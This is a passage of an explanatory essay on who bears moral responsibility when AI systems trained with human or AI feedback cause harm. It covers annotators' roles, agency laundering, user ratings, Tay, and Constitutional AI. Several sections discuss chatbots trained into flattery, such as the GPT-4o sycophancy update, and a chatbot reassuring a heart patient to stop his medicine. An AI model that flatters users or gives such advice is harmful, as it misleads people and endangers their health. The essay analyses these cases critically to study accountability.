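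Developers of open-source software often reject even that much. Grodzinsky and colleagues discuss interviews with people who worked on a tool for making deepfakes, realistic fake images or videos of people. Some of them said that their licence prevented them from restricting users, that somebody else would have built the tool anyway, or that only users are responsible for how they use a tool. The licence is a poor excuse, since the project chose it. The argument that somebody else would have built the tool has some force as a claim about causes, but it doesn't excuse the developers, any more than a getaway driver is excused because another driver was available. Other developers interviewed did feel responsible for later uses and had tried to make harmful ones more difficult.

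RLHF is much more general than a deepfake tool, and most of its uses are harmless, so its inventors have a good case that they aren't responsible for how much weight a company gives users' ratings years later. They are responsible for describing the method honestly, including the failures they know about. If they publish code with a default value of $\beta$ and don't explain what $\beta$ does, they share responsibility with the engineers who leave it unchanged. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* similarly suggests that the makers of a pre-trained model may be partly to blame for a later harm if they didn't properly specify the model's intended use.

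Grodzinsky and colleagues also draw a middle position from the philosopher Goetze. Developers whose software causes harm may be like parents whose child does wrong. They can feel ashamed and owe others an account of what happened without being directly to blame. Grodzinsky and colleagues accept this for some open-source work, but they insist that developers who never tried to anticipate the problems are more directly responsible.

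The inventor of a training method is sometimes also the engineer who uses it. OpenAI's researchers developed InstructGPT's training and chose its settings, so an excuse that applies to publishing a method would not apply to everything they did.

### Acting for one person or for many

Designers also have to decide whose point of view an agent should take. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem. If an artificial agent isn't responsible for its own choices, it makes them on behalf of some human, but it is often unclear which one. It might act for what Thoma calls a low-level agent, such as its user or the person who used to make the decision, or for a high-level agent, such as a designer or regulator who can control the choices of many artificial agents at once.

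Thoma shows that the answer matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At one, the team will certainly save one person. At the other, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, but many people would choose to save one for certain, and Thoma finds nothing irrational or immoral in that choice.

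A designer, however, might have to settle a hundred independent cases like this at once, all in the same way. The safe option then saves 100 people. The gamble saves 150 on average, and it does worse than the safe option only if it fails at least 67 times, which has a probability below 0.5%. Insisting on the safe option now looks unreasonable. Thoma gives a similar example of a self-driving car choosing between a 0.3% chance of killing one pedestrian if it stays in lane and a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car if it changes lanes. A driver might stay in lane to rule out killing two people. But over 100,000 such cases, staying in lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200.

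Developers usually train agents to achieve the highest average score, which makes the agents neutral about risk. Thoma argues that this tacitly adopts the designer's point of view. When the reward is learned from people, the agent's attitude to risk may depend on what the annotators compare. If they judge only outcomes, training will favour a gamble with a higher average reward over a safe option. If they judge the decision before the outcome is known and prefer the safe option, their caution becomes part of the reward. The reward designer's choice of what to show the annotators can therefore determine on whose behalf the agent acts, perhaps without the designer noticing.

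That choice affects who can fairly be held responsible for the results. If cars drive as cautiously as individual drivers want and more people die overall, the designers can object that they were following the drivers' wishes. A driver whose car takes a gamble that is better overall, but saves nobody, can object that he would never have taken it. Thoma therefore doubts the common view that designers and users share responsibility for what an agent does.

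Thoma's examples make it hard to blame both parties for the same choice, but each can still answer for a different one. The designer answers for the point of view the agent takes, because users can't choose it unless she lets them, and the user answers for relying on an agent whose attitude to risk he knew. Thoma allows that if designers copy users' attitudes as well as they can but give users no control, the agent acts for the users, but the designers may still carry most of the responsibility.

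A chatbot's tone raises the same problem. One person may reasonably want praise for a short story, but a designer has to consider the effects of habitual praise across hundreds of millions of conversations, some of them about medicine. OpenAI acknowledged that a single default can't suit everyone. Thoma mentions the principle that designers who don't know what users want should adopt the most cautious attitude to risk that is still reasonable. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that an overly cautious financial adviser also harms a client, by depriving her of likely gains. If they are right, a cautious default reflects the designer's own attitude to risk, and the designer should be able to defend it.

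### Handing supervision to the user

Developers can also change who answers for an agent by deciding who supervises it. Clatterbuck and colleagues build on an argument by the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank together. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult started the robbery and would step in if necessary, so the adult bears most of the responsibility. People who supervise an AI agent are in a similar position to the adult.

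They compare two crashes from 2016. In one, a Tesla in its self-driving mode hit a truck. If the company had told the driver to watch the road and he was able to take over, it could make sense to hold him accountable. In the other, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus. If the person inside had no supervising role, and Google's staff monitored the car's performance and updated its software, then Google was at least partly responsible. Google accepted some responsibility for the crash.

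It isn't enough for a developer to make users the supervisors of everything, and Clatterbuck and colleagues use a fatal crash from 2018 to show why. One of Uber's self-driving test cars detected something ahead 5.6 seconds before it hit a pedestrian, but alerted the test driver only 0.2 seconds before the impact. At 39 miles per hour, a car travels about 3.5 metres in 0.2 seconds. Uber had disabled an automatic braking system that the driver believed was working. She says she was watching a work chat channel as instructed, whereas Uber says she was supposed to check it only when she wasn't driving. Federal investigators named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and prosecutors charged only her, but the head of the investigators' agency also criticised Uber's "inadequate safety culture".

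People grow complacent when they watch a machine that nearly always works, and Clatterbuck and colleagues think Uber should have known this even if the driver didn't. A supervisor needs enough time, information and attention to change what happens. If an AI agent shows its user a list of 4,000 files and gives them ten seconds to approve deleting them all, the user's click transfers very little responsibility. The developer who designed that request still answers for most of the result.

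Users take on a real share of the responsibility when they make an informed choice. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a developer that offers travel assistants that vary in caution, and publishes how many flights each one missed and how long its users spent in airports. A traveller who picks the boldest assistant after reading these figures can't complain much about one missed flight. The developer still has to decide which options to offer. It might be reckless to sell an investment assistant that put a client's savings into lottery tickets, even to someone who wanted it.

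### Many hands and one company

Inside a large company, it can be hard to find anyone whose decision explains a failure. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and in 1996 Helen Nissenbaum described it as one of four barriers to accountability in computing. According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, she found it at several levels. No one in a company makes all the development decisions, separate groups build separate parts, the software depends on other software, and the hardware may also be at fault. Machine learning makes the problem worse because developers build on models that many people made, such as the reward model that the *Rufus-Air* team borrowed.

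OpenAI says that it often combines many small, independently tested adjustments into one ChatGPT update. After the GPT-4o update, each group that made a change could have defended it. Possibly no single employee knew about the testers' unease, the earlier discussions of sycophancy and the new signal's tendency to reward approval.

One reply is that the company is itself a responsible agent, as List and Courtenage both accept. It controlled every part of the training and could have delayed the release. It is less clear that the company knew what would happen, since arguably only its employees know things, and each of them knew only part of it. But the company also decides who talks to whom before a launch. If its procedures kept employees from putting together what they knew, it answers for those procedures, whether or not it has a mind of its own.

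A company can also answer in the literal sense, by explaining what happened, when no employee can. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* adopts the political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can question it and perhaps impose sanctions. The actor can be whoever is best able to explain the harm, even if someone else caused it, and the company has the records and can question its staff. Paying for the damage would not be enough, because focusing only on who must compensate whom overlooks answerability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out.

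Using an outside supplier's code doesn't remove this duty. In 2023, some ChatGPT users could see the titles of other people's conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attributed this to a bug in an open-source library and said the company felt awful about it. Grodzinsky and colleagues interpret this as regret without responsibility, which may be unfair, since his post was short and also announced a fix. OpenAI is responsible for relying on the library to protect its users' privacy, even though the library's developers are responsible for the bug.

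Even when the company is held responsible, each employee still answers for what their job allowed them to do. An executive who sets a release date too early to allow proper testing is more responsible than an engineer who raised concerns and was overruled. In the Uber case, people working on the car had reportedly warned that it wasn't ready for the road. They had done at least part of what their role required, and their warnings make it harder for those who ignored them to claim they didn't know.

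After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. It also promised to stop a launch over problems such as deception or personality, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the trial with users had gone well. The company didn't say who would decide. But if it releases another model despite its testers' doubts, it can no longer say that its procedures didn't require anyone to take them seriously.

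## What do the people who give feedback answer for?

Suppose an annotator compared two replies to a man who hoped to stop taking his heart medicine. One reply told him he was right to stop, and the other told him to ask his doctor first. She picked the first, and her choice became one of many thousands used to train a chatbot's reward function. Whether she did anything wrong depends partly on what the developer had asked her to do. Her recorded choice would be the same whether she was guessing what the company wanted, reporting what she believed, or deciding how a chatbot ought to treat people.

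### Three jobs behind the same click

Coyne calls the annotators' three jobs extension, evidence and authority. In extension, the designers can't judge every answer themselves, so annotators answer as they think the designers would. If the designers disagree with a label, they have no reason to keep it. In evidence, annotators know or notice something the designers don't, and the designers would be irrational to ignore it. It might be a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or a community's view, such as whether people find a word offensive. In authority, the annotators are a kind of "mini-legislature". Their choices give the designers a reason to act because of who the annotators are, whether or not the designers think they chose correctly.

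Coyne thinks that annotators hired to label answers have this authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the public, and that the company probably has to consent to it too. He argues that annotators can have authority over a company even though they take instructions from it, because the company could set up the process and then keep its distance. Governments do this with independent agencies, some of which even supervise the governments that set them up.

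The table summarises how each job should affect a developer's choices.

| Job | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Against the designers' own labels, or against other annotators | Usually a single verdict |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Against other annotators | Usually a single verdict |
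| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Not by agreement, since people's views differ | As percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Not by agreement, for the same reason | By a rule that needs a moral defence, with majority rule as the usual starting point |

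Majority voting makes sense for factual questions because a group can be more reliable than its members. If five annotators judge a dose independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. But if a confidently worded wrong answer tends to mislead them, so that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time, and a larger panel would do worse. All five may have done their best, and the person who chose them for a question they couldn't answer is more to blame for the result than they are.

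According to Coyne, extension tends to leave all responsibility with the developer, while evidence and authority spread some of it to others, because both give the developer grounds for not interfering. With evidence, the annotators' share depends on how well the developer chose and questioned them. A builder who relies on a surveyor's report is less to blame if the ground gives way, but only if the surveyor was qualified and the builder asked about the right piece of land. The surveyor is responsible for what the report says, but the builder still has to answer for relying on it.

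Annotators could bear more responsibility if they had more authority, but they would need more than a vote. Legislators can debate a law, take advice, see its effects and repeal it. An annotator who picks one of two answers and never learns what happened next can do none of this. A company that wanted the public to share responsibility for its chatbot would have to let the panel giving feedback do much of what legislators can do.

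Coyne thinks the role of the people who give feedback should depend on the kind of question. Judging whether a chatbot is right about a dose calls for evidence. Its tone can be a matter for extension, since a company has a claim to decide how its own product talks. He favours authority for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. He accepts that the election has a factual answer, but thinks the public should have a say in whether the chatbot gives it.

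One reply can raise all these questions at once, so Coyne recommends collecting separate judgements on each. Somebody then has to decide how much each judgement counts, and he notes that the designers, outside evidence or a representative body could settle that too. If nobody assigns the decision, whoever sets the weights makes it.

### What two companies asked of their annotators

InstructGPT is Coyne's clearest example of extension. Its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and by proxy to OpenAI's. They tended to reject annotator applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time, and they graded the applicants' sample answers themselves. If an annotator in such a project correctly guesses that the researchers would prefer the reassuring reply about heart medicine, the judgement is the researchers' and they answer for it.

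Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did nearly the opposite in 2022, when they trained a chatbot to be helpful and harmless. They mostly let crowdworkers interpret those two words for themselves. They chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. They did not filter them by agreement, and banned only a few whose work was very poor. They hoped for the "wisdom of the crowd", which Coyne takes as a sign that they were collecting evidence. An annotator who prefers the reassuring reply here is giving her own opinion, so she has more to answer for.

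Both projects gave the people who provided feedback more than one role. OpenAI also tested how well applicants could recognise sensitive speech and asked them to rate how well they could do so for different groups, as if it wanted evidence from them. Anthropic's researchers discussed hard cases with the crowdworkers in a Slack channel, which mixed the researchers' judgement with the crowdworkers' evidence. Coyne grants that this may have been a practical necessity.

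Vague instructions cause more trouble for an annotator. OpenAI, for example, told annotators to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that this leaves them unsure whether to apply company policy, their own understanding of the words, or their community's. Suppose an annotator thinks flattery is bad for people but believes the company wants a warm chatbot. If her job is extension, she should pick the flattering reply, and if it is evidence, she should pick the candid one. Nobody can fairly blame her for choosing the wrong standard if the developer never told her which to use.

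An annotator's duty is clearer when she is asked a narrower question. In another 2022 project, DeepMind asked annotators whether answers broke particular rules, such as a rule against offering financial advice. An annotator who says that a reply telling a user which shares to buy follows this rule has plainly made a mistake, but DeepMind is responsible if the rule itself is foolish.

### When a developer hides behind its annotators

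Suppose a company announces that a representative panel of the public decides how its chatbot talks about politics. Behind the scenes, staff remove panel members who often disagree with them and train the others with worked examples. When the chatbot causes outrage, the company says that it deferred to the public. Coyne calls this misattribution, because the company's public description doesn't match the actual process. The company has kept most of the responsibility, even though part of it seems to have moved to the panel.

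Coyne suggests the name "responsibility laundering" and presents it as a risk, without accusing a particular company. The InstructGPT researchers avoided it by stating openly whose preferences they used. The idea comes from *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, in which Rubel, Castro and Pham describe a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject. She could do it herself but would rather avoid the anger of the people who teach it, so she appoints a committee of colleagues she knows want it gone. When the teachers complain, she tells them the committee decided.

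On their definition, a person launders her agency if she meets five conditions:

1. She is morally responsible for some matter.
2. She makes sure that another person, group or process has a causal part in it.
3. She implies that this other party has some morally relevant quality, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. She thereby obscures how large her own causal part is.
5. As a result, she fails to account properly for what happened.

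The name comes from money laundering, in which criminals mix illegal cash with the takings of an honest business. The chair deceives her colleagues, but Rubel et al. think the deeper wrong is that she prevents her colleagues from asking for her real reasons.

They contrast her with a chair who also wants the subject abolished and knows that any full committee would abolish it, but appoints one because she believes the department should be run democratically. The second chair has to account only for her decision to delegate. A developer can therefore let the public decide a question even if it expects to like the answer, provided it would have accepted a different one. An investigator could check whether it would have by finding out what happened to annotators who disagreed with the staff and how often the staff overruled a label.

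The choice of panel matters as well. Coyne's examples of authority include jury learning, a method from 2022. It models each annotator separately and lets a practitioner choose which groups decide a verdict and in what proportions. This makes the choice of jurors visible, but whoever picks the proportions can still do what the first chair did.

A true statement can also be used to launder agency. In 2017, reporters at ProPublica found that Facebook let advertisers target people in antisemitic categories that an algorithm had built from users' profiles. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said the company had never intended or anticipated such a use. Rubel and colleagues don't doubt her, but they object that pointing to the algorithm drew attention away from Facebook's reasons for running the system with so little supervision. A developer that explained a chatbot's flattery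 by saying "our users liked it" would do much the same, because it would leave out who decided to reward the chatbot for being liked. Even a developer that truly defers to its annotators usually defers only about which answers are better. It still sets $\beta$ and decides whether to release the model.

### What a paid annotator controls and knows

One annotator has little influence over the finished model, as the single changed vote in the flattery example showed. Her instructions limit her further, and if she refuses a task, somebody else will probably do it. But she controls her own answer, as long as she can afford to answer honestly.

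How much an annotator risks by labelling honestly depends on how the developer treats disagreement. If she can decline a comparison, as in the 2017 experiments, she can easily avoid guessing when she is unsure, provided that declining doesn't reduce her pay or count against her. If the developer drops annotators whose labels differ too often from its own, she can lose her job for an honest judgement. Kaufmann and colleagues report that crowdworkers work mainly for money, so this is a serious threat. A researcher who labels answers for her own project risks much less by disagreeing.

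Carrying out such a threat could also remove careful people. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a study of RLHF for language models in which the researchers agreed with freelance annotators in only 38% of cases on a sentiment task and 46% on a summary task. On a small subset of the tasks, the researchers agreed with one another only 60% of the time. They might have failed the 75% standard OpenAI used for applicants if they had been judged against one another.

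An annotator usually sees a prompt and some answers. She may not know which product they are for, who will use it or how much weight her judgement will get. If she works through an outside platform, as some of Anthropic's annotators do, she may have no one at the developer to ask. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that annotators can misunderstand the task, and note that some researchers try to prevent this with detailed guidelines, in-person meetings or a chat channel. They also expect tired annotators to give worse feedback, though they knew of no study that had measured this in reinforcement learning. If the questions always come in the same order, tiredness will affect the same ones each time. The people who set the order, deadlines and session length are partly responsible for those mistakes.

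How far a rater's ignorance of the product excuses her depends on whether she can see the harm in the answer. She doesn't need to know anything about the product to see that telling a heart patient to stop his medicine could be dangerous. If she had time to read the reply and picked it because it sounded kind, she can be blamed for that judgement, unless her instructions told her to consider only tone. Her ignorance is a better excuse if she preferred the warmer of two comments on a short story, because she couldn't tell from her screen that thousands of such choices, together with a small $\beta$, could produce a chatbot that flatters almost everyone.

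### Users who don't know they are teaching

Many users who press a thumbs-up button probably mean only that an answer helped, or want to say thank you. Developers can use these ratings in training, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4o update. Users get no instructions or pay, and may not know that their ratings can be used this way.

Such ratings can't be extension, because nobody has told the users what the designers want. They have no authority either, because the people who choose to press the button aren't a representative sample, and the company hasn't asked them to decide anything for others. At most, the ratings are evidence about what pleased those who pressed it. A user who doesn't know about the training isn't to blame for its results, and a sentence in the terms of service that hardly anybody reads does little to change that.

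People may judge differently when they do know. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool of Washington University in St. Louis tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers that seem unfair.

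In the first experiment of *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) analyzed responses from 213 participants. Each participant responded to 24 offers to split $10, half from an AI and half from other people. The offers gave the participant between $1 and $6, and the researchers counted anything below $4 as unfair. They told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and showed them a webcam icon as a reminder. They told the other 103 nothing about training. Participants who thought they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers, but the two groups treated fair offers alike.

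These participants may only have wanted a more generous opponent later, so the second experiment added a group who were told that other people would face the AI instead of them. The analysis included 107 people in this group, 127 who were training an AI for themselves and 101 who were told nothing about training. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the third group did, and they did not differ significantly from each other. It seems that people will give up money to influence how an AI treats strangers.

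Participants didn't give up much money, though. They received 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents, and less than a cent on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently if more money were at stake.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments that showed the same change in behaviour, whether or not participants could benefit from the training. The change lasted when people who had trained an AI played again, even though the researchers told them that their choices would no longer train anything. The researchers didn't ask participants about their motives. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from WashU, the researchers' university, Kool cautions that participants may not have been thinking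 about future consequences, and that the experiment may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

The results matter for the knowledge condition, whatever people's motives were. If people choose differently once they know that an AI will learn from them, someone who didn't know this may have given a different rating than they would have if asked what the AI should learn. A developer can use the rating as evidence of what that person liked, but not as their decision about how the model should behave.

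People can know that their choices will train an AI without knowing what it will learn from them. The participants never learned how the AI would use their choices. According to the 2023 paper, it could have learned to make fair offers, to earn as much as possible for itself or even to leave the participants with as little as possible. Similarly, users who read a notice saying "your feedback may be used for training" still don't know what the developer will use their feedback to teach the AI.

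A developer may choose not to tell people that their reactions are training an AI, because people who know this no longer react as they normally would. The developer then gets more natural reactions, but the people it kept uninformed can't fairly share responsibility for what it does with those reactions.

### Careless and dishonest feedback

One could regard annotators as measuring instruments, except that they can decide to stop measuring and make up a number. The developer picks them, tells them what to measure and replaces them if their readings look wrong, and nobody blames a thermometer for a badly heated house. The comparison fits extension quite well, and it explains why it would be unfair to hold one contractor responsible for a chatbot.

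Kaufmann and colleagues describe straightlining, in which someone keeps choosing the same option whatever the question. Suppose 20 of the 100 annotators in the flattery example always click on the left-hand reply, while the other 80 still favor flattery 60–40. If the software puts each reply on the left half the time, the vote is about 58 to 42 for flattery, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the chatbot flatters 96% of the time. If the candid reply is always on the left, the vote is 52 to 48 for candor, and the chatbot flatters 31% of the time.

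The 20 annotators were equally careless in both cases, so whoever arranged the replies on the screen caused the difference between the two chatbots. The annotators answer for taking money for judgements they didn't make, much as a safety inspector does wrong by signing a form without looking at the lift, even if it is safe. If the company gave them four seconds to compare two long medical answers, it deserves most of the blame for their carelessness.

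People who deliberately give bad feedback have less of an excuse. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users taught it to be racist, sexist and antisemitic, and Microsoft had to shut it down within 16 hours. These users knew that Tay was learning and wanted the result they got, so they met the knowledge condition better than most paid annotators do. Each user may have made little difference, but people who join a group effort to cause harm are to blame for taking part, even if the effort would have succeeded without them. Microsoft also answers for letting strangers teach its chatbot in public without enough protection against abuse.

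Some false feedback is well meant. A user might give a thumbs-down to every answer a chatbot gives about medicine, including accurate ones, because she thinks it should leave the subject to doctors. Her feedback is misleading if the developer wants to know which answers are correct, but reasonable if the developer wants the public to help decide what the chatbot should discuss. A developer that gives her only a thumbs-down button hasn't told her which of these it wants, so it can't fairly accuse her of dishonesty.

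## Who answers when an AI model gives the feedback?

A developer can avoid tired, careless and dishonest annotators by having an AI model compare the answers, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The model follows written instructions and can make hundreds of thousands of comparisons cheaply. But if the finished chatbot tells the man with the heart condition to stop taking his medicine, there may be no annotator who picked that reply. The developer can point out that its instructions never asked for such advice, and blame the model that applied them.

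### From a principle to a reward

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that later work builds on. The team, at Anthropic, wanted to train a chatbot, without any human judgements about harm, to refuse harmful requests and explain why. They trained it in two stages and wrote 16 principles for each, which they called a constitution.

In the first stage, a chatbot already trained with RLHF to be helpful answered requests meant to provoke harmful answers, such as one for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The team had the chatbot criticise its answer using a randomly chosen principle, then rewrite it. They did this four times for each of about 183,000 requests and trained a base model to imitate the rewritten answers.

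The second stage replaced the human comparisons:

1. The model from the first stage wrote two answers to a request.
2. A separate model, the grader, received the conversation, both answers and one principle drawn at random. One principle asked for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
3. The team recorded how probable the grader made each choice. If it gave the first answer 70%, the comparison went into the data as 70–30, much as if 70 annotators in 100 had chosen that answer.
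4. They mixed about 183,000 of these comparisons with about 135,000 human judgements of helpfulness and trained one reward model on both.
5. They trained the chatbot against that reward model, as in ordinary RLHF.

People therefore still judged helpfulness, wrote the principles and supplied worked examples for the grader. Crowdworkers also tested the new chatbot and preferred it to ones trained on human judgements of harm, though the team had told them to favour refusals that gave reasons over evasive ones. The annotators who made the older judgements had not been given that instruction.

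Engineers' settings mattered here too. In one version, the grader wrote out its reasoning before choosing, which pushed its probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and the chatbot learned to give more extreme answers. The team therefore capped each probability at 60%. A 99% verdict would have meant a gap of $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ between the two rewards. The cap cut this to $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.405$, the same gap as 60 votes in 100, whatever principle the grader was applying.

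### What developers publish now

Anthropic's constitution has since become a detailed public document. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude, its family of models. Anthropic uses the document at several stages of training. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude uses the principles to criticise and revise its own responses, and according to TechInformed, the resulting training data for future models includes rankings of possible responses.

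OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". It covers conflicting instructions, risky situations, honesty and personality, among other things. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the document. It calls the Model Spec a "north star" and says the company is still bringing its systems closer to it.

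Anthropic calls its constitution the "final authority" on how it wants Claude to be and behave, which comes close to admitting authorship of at least Claude's values. It also says that publishing the document lets people tell which of Claude's behaviours are intended. This is useful, but calling a behaviour unintended doesn't excuse it. Critics can ask Anthropic to defend any passage that recommends what Claude did. If the constitution rules the behaviour out, they can ask why the training failed and why nobody noticed before release.

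The responsibilities of everyone else are less clear. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, objects that the constitution leaves ultimate authority with Anthropic but gives little detail about what this means for users and for developers who build on Claude. A business that sells a medical assistant based on Claude needs that detail to know which mistakes it is supposed to catch.

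Developers also use narrower instructions. The grader that labelled OLMo 2's preference data used a written rubric, and for mathematics and code a program can often check the answer without a grader. If a company rewards a coding agent whenever its code passes a set of tests, somebody wrote or chose those tests. An investigator can inspect them almost as easily as the crumb-sweeping robot's reward function, which anyone could read.

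### Who wrote the verdicts?

One argument that written principles return authorship to the developer is that people can learn more from them than from human labels. Bai and colleagues point out that even when a company publishes tens of thousands of labels, nobody can summarise their combined effect. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that a constitution makes a model's values much easier for the public to understand and debate than crowdworkers' choices do. An investigator can also ask whoever wrote a principle why they included it, but has no such person to ask about a reward gap of 0.405.

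The developer can correct a principle as well as explain it. When Anthropic's researchers trained their chatbot for too long, it became harsh towards people who made harmful requests, or kept adding reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and accusation, which seemed to help. If human annotators had given the feedback, the researchers would have had to write new instructions and collect new judgements.

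But a principle's effect depends on how the grader applies it. Suppose the grader has to choose which of the two replies to the heart patient a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would give. Telling him he is right might be friendlier, but sending him to his doctor might be wiser. The principle doesn't rank the four virtues, so the choice depends on how the grader learned to use those words from text by millions of people who didn't know their writing would be used to grade a chatbot. A reward model's base model influences its scores in the same way, but the grader's influence comes one step earlier, in the comparisons used to train the reward model.

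Some evidence suggests that the grader contributes a lot. Bai and colleagues varied the number of principles in the first stage of their method and found no significant effect on how harmless the rewritten answers were. *C3AI* (2025) describes work by Kundu and colleagues in which a few general principles about the good of humanity were enough to produce a relatively harmless assistant. The model's earlier training probably supplied the details. Kundu and colleagues also found that specific principles gave finer control, so the wording matters, and a developer that writes more specific principles leaves less for the grader to decide.

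Anthropic has partly moved away from specific rules. A spokesperson told Fortune that models need to "generalize and apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules", and that the company wants Claude to understand the reasons behind them. This may well produce better behaviour in situations nobody foresaw, but it also makes it harder to tell which parts of a verdict came from the constitution.

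Coyne treats Constitutional AI as a mixture of his models. The designers' choice of principles is extension, because the principles are specific enough to carry the designers' own preferences. The grader's verdicts are closer to evidence, drawn from its training text, about what the words mean and how people apply them. They might reflect independent moral thinking, a community's standards or some of each. Coyne thinks this mixture is often incoherent when human annotators have to do both jobs at once. Dividing the jobs between the designers and the grader seems less confused, but it has a different weakness. A developer can choose qualified annotators and ask them the right question, but it can't do either with the people who wrote old web pages.

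Those authors have causal responsibility at most. Someone who once wrote a forum post about good manners couldn't meaningfully influence the chatbot's medical advice and had no reason to expect to. The annotators' old share of responsibility goes to the developer, who chose the grader and can test it, unless the grader can itself be a fitting target of blame. Bai and colleagues tested their models on 438 comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and found that large models did nearly as well as reward models trained on human feedback. A developer that skips such tests can't blame the grader for a verdict that testing could have revealed.

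Asking the grader to explain itself is only a partial remedy. Bai and colleagues found that their chatbot's criticisms of its own answers were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the rewritten answers were generally less harmful. The criticisms can't fully explain the improvement, so an investigator shouldn't treat them as a reliable record of why an answer changed.

Models may also have helped to write the principles. Claude's constitution lists "several Claude models" among its authors, alongside Anthropic's staff. One model could therefore have written a sentence that then shaped the training of the next. The staff who decided to keep that sentence would still be responsible for it, as an editor is for a passage that someone else drafted.

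### When a panel chooses the principles

A developer can also ask the public which principles a model should follow. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults, chosen to represent the adult population by age, gender, income and geography. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. The organisers, from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, turned the results into a constitution and trained a model on it.

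The organisers made many decisions. They excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, and they wrote 21 statements to start the voting, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution. During moderation, they cut 1,127 statements to 275. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because changing a constitution would not give the model that ability.

They also chose the formula for picking winners. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and each statement $s$ received the score

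$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

The score is the product of the shares of each group $g$ that agreed with a statement. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule, but a majority wasn't enough. Suppose everyone in the larger group, about 65% of participants, supported a statement, and so did 70% of the smaller group. About 89% of all participants would agree with it, but it would score only 0.70. A statement with 86% support in both groups would score 0.74.

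The cut-off was 0.723, so only the less popular of these two statements would get in. The organisers had good reason to protect the smaller group, but the exact cut-off came from their decision to include 95 distinct ideas. They chose that number to match Anthropic's existing constitution, partly to avoid problems in training. The length of that constitution therefore determined how much agreement the public's ideas needed.

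Huang and colleagues trained a second model on Anthropic's constitution, keeping everything else the same, to see what difference the text made. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. The team had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles, but the comparison is good evidence that the choice of text affects behaviour.

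The panel did not decide how to weigh one principle against another. Huang and colleagues say they left such trade-offs to the model. Suppose one principle favours the friendlier reply and another the more accurate one. For the heart patient, a grader might give the reassuring reply 90% under the first and 20% under the second. If training draws each principle equally often, the average is 55%, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 and an even starting point, the chatbot reassures him 88% of the time. If a second, similarly worded principle about friendliness gets onto the list, the average rises to 67% and the chatbot reassures him 99.9% of the time. The organisers merged similar statements to prevent this. But merging also gives every idea the same weight, even if people care about some much more than others.

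The participants knew that their rules would be used to train a chatbot, so they knew more than a user who presses a thumbs-up button. But they saw no examples of how a model would apply the rules and could not discuss them with one another. Someone who voted for friendliness is responsible for the view that chatbots should be friendly, but hardly at all for the advice about heart medicine. The organisers are responsible for the moderation, the formula and the wording. A developer that releases such a model is responsible for the trade-offs it left open and for the release itself.

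Coyne thinks the collective version probably mixes authority with evidence, since the grader extends the judgement of a representative body. The panel could then bear a larger share of the responsibility, provided the developer had agreed to be bound by its decisions. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the responsibility that comes with "potentially invoking democratic legitimacy", avoid claiming to speak for the American public, and have published their data so that others can check what they left out. A company that used the panel's name without these precautions would be disguising its own responsibility. Inviting comments on a finished document gives the public still less control. Another Lawfare article leaves open whether outsiders who examine Claude's constitution will have any real power to amend it.

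### A judge who gives reasons

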